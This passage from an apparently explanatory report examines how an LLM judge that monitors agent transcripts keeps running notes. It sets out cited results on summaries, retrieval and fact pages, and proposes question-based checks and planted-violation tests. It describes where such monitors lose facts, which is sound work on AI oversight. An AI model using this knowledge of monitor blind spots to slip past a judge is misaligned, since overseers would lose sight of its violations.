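The original text was much more useful than either kind of summary. But many of the runs fitted in the model's window of about 32,000 tokens, which favours the original text. MemAgent had only about 4,000 tokens and dropped the beginning of its notes when it ran out. The systems also wrote their memories without access to the questions, whereas a judge has its rubric in advance. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about compressed notes, but they don't measure how much a judge would lose by using them.

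To find where the losses occurred, Zhao and colleagues ran a separate test in a simulated grid world. The model answered 46% of the questions correctly when given the original steps containing the evidence. Accuracy fell to 27% with MemoryBank's summaries of those steps, and to 26% when the system also had to find the right summaries, so nearly all of the loss came from writing the summaries. With HippoRAG2, which stores facts in a graph, accuracy fell to 37% and then to 21%, so more of the loss came from searching than from writing. Even with the original evidence, the model got more than half of the questions wrong, and better notes wouldn't fix those errors.

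In other settings, the search method can matter more than how memories are written. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), which used 1,540 questions about conversations, the search method changed accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while how memories were written changed it by only 3 to 8. A judge that relies only on running notes has no search step, so it can't be improved this way.

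A reader can also misuse correct notes. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had an agent add up numbers from 120 files while a program kept a running total in its notes. In an early version, the total was right in all 30 runs, but the agent gave a wrong answer in five because it added a number that the total already included. When the notes stated which files the total covered, the agent succeeded in all five reruns. This is another reason for a judge's notes to give the range of steps that "no payments" covers.

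### Asking about tool state from the notes alone

A check that takes less work is to give a model only the notes and ask it factual questions, such as which orders are open, how much the agent has paid and which tool calls have no result yet. A program can compute many of the answers from the tool results, so people don't have to label verdicts. Repeating the questions after each judge call can also show which handover lost a fact.

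Using this check on a judge's notes is a proposal, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a similar test with three versions of the log from each of 12 real agent sessions. One was the last 100,000 characters of the original log, another was a log of the whole session shortened to fit the same limit, and the third was a page of current facts that a program maintained. A model read one version and answered up to six questions, and a program marked its answers against computed ones. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 5, and a perfect score is 1.

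| Question | End of original log | Shortened log | Page of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files did the agent touch? | 0.13 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Which calls are unfinished? | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All six questions | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| All except unfinished calls | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The score for unfinished calls also has a base-rate problem. Eleven of the 12 sessions had none, so a model could score 0.92 by always answering "none". A test of a judge's notes therefore needs enough runs with open orders, unfinished calls and payments. It also needs questions about early events, because the end of the original log alone was enough to score 0.83 on the user's latest request.

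The page of facts had an advantage because its developers designed the questions and the page together. To avoid giving a judge's notes the same advantage, someone who hasn't seen their format should write the questions from the rubric.

Some evidence suggests that such questions measure something useful. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same agent six different memory systems, it completed more tasks with the systems that answered questions more accurately. The correlation was 0.96 in a text-based game and 0.98 for database queries. Six systems are a small sample, and completing a task differs from judging a transcript. A judge can also misread notes that pass this check, so a team still needs to test the judge's verdicts on planted violations.
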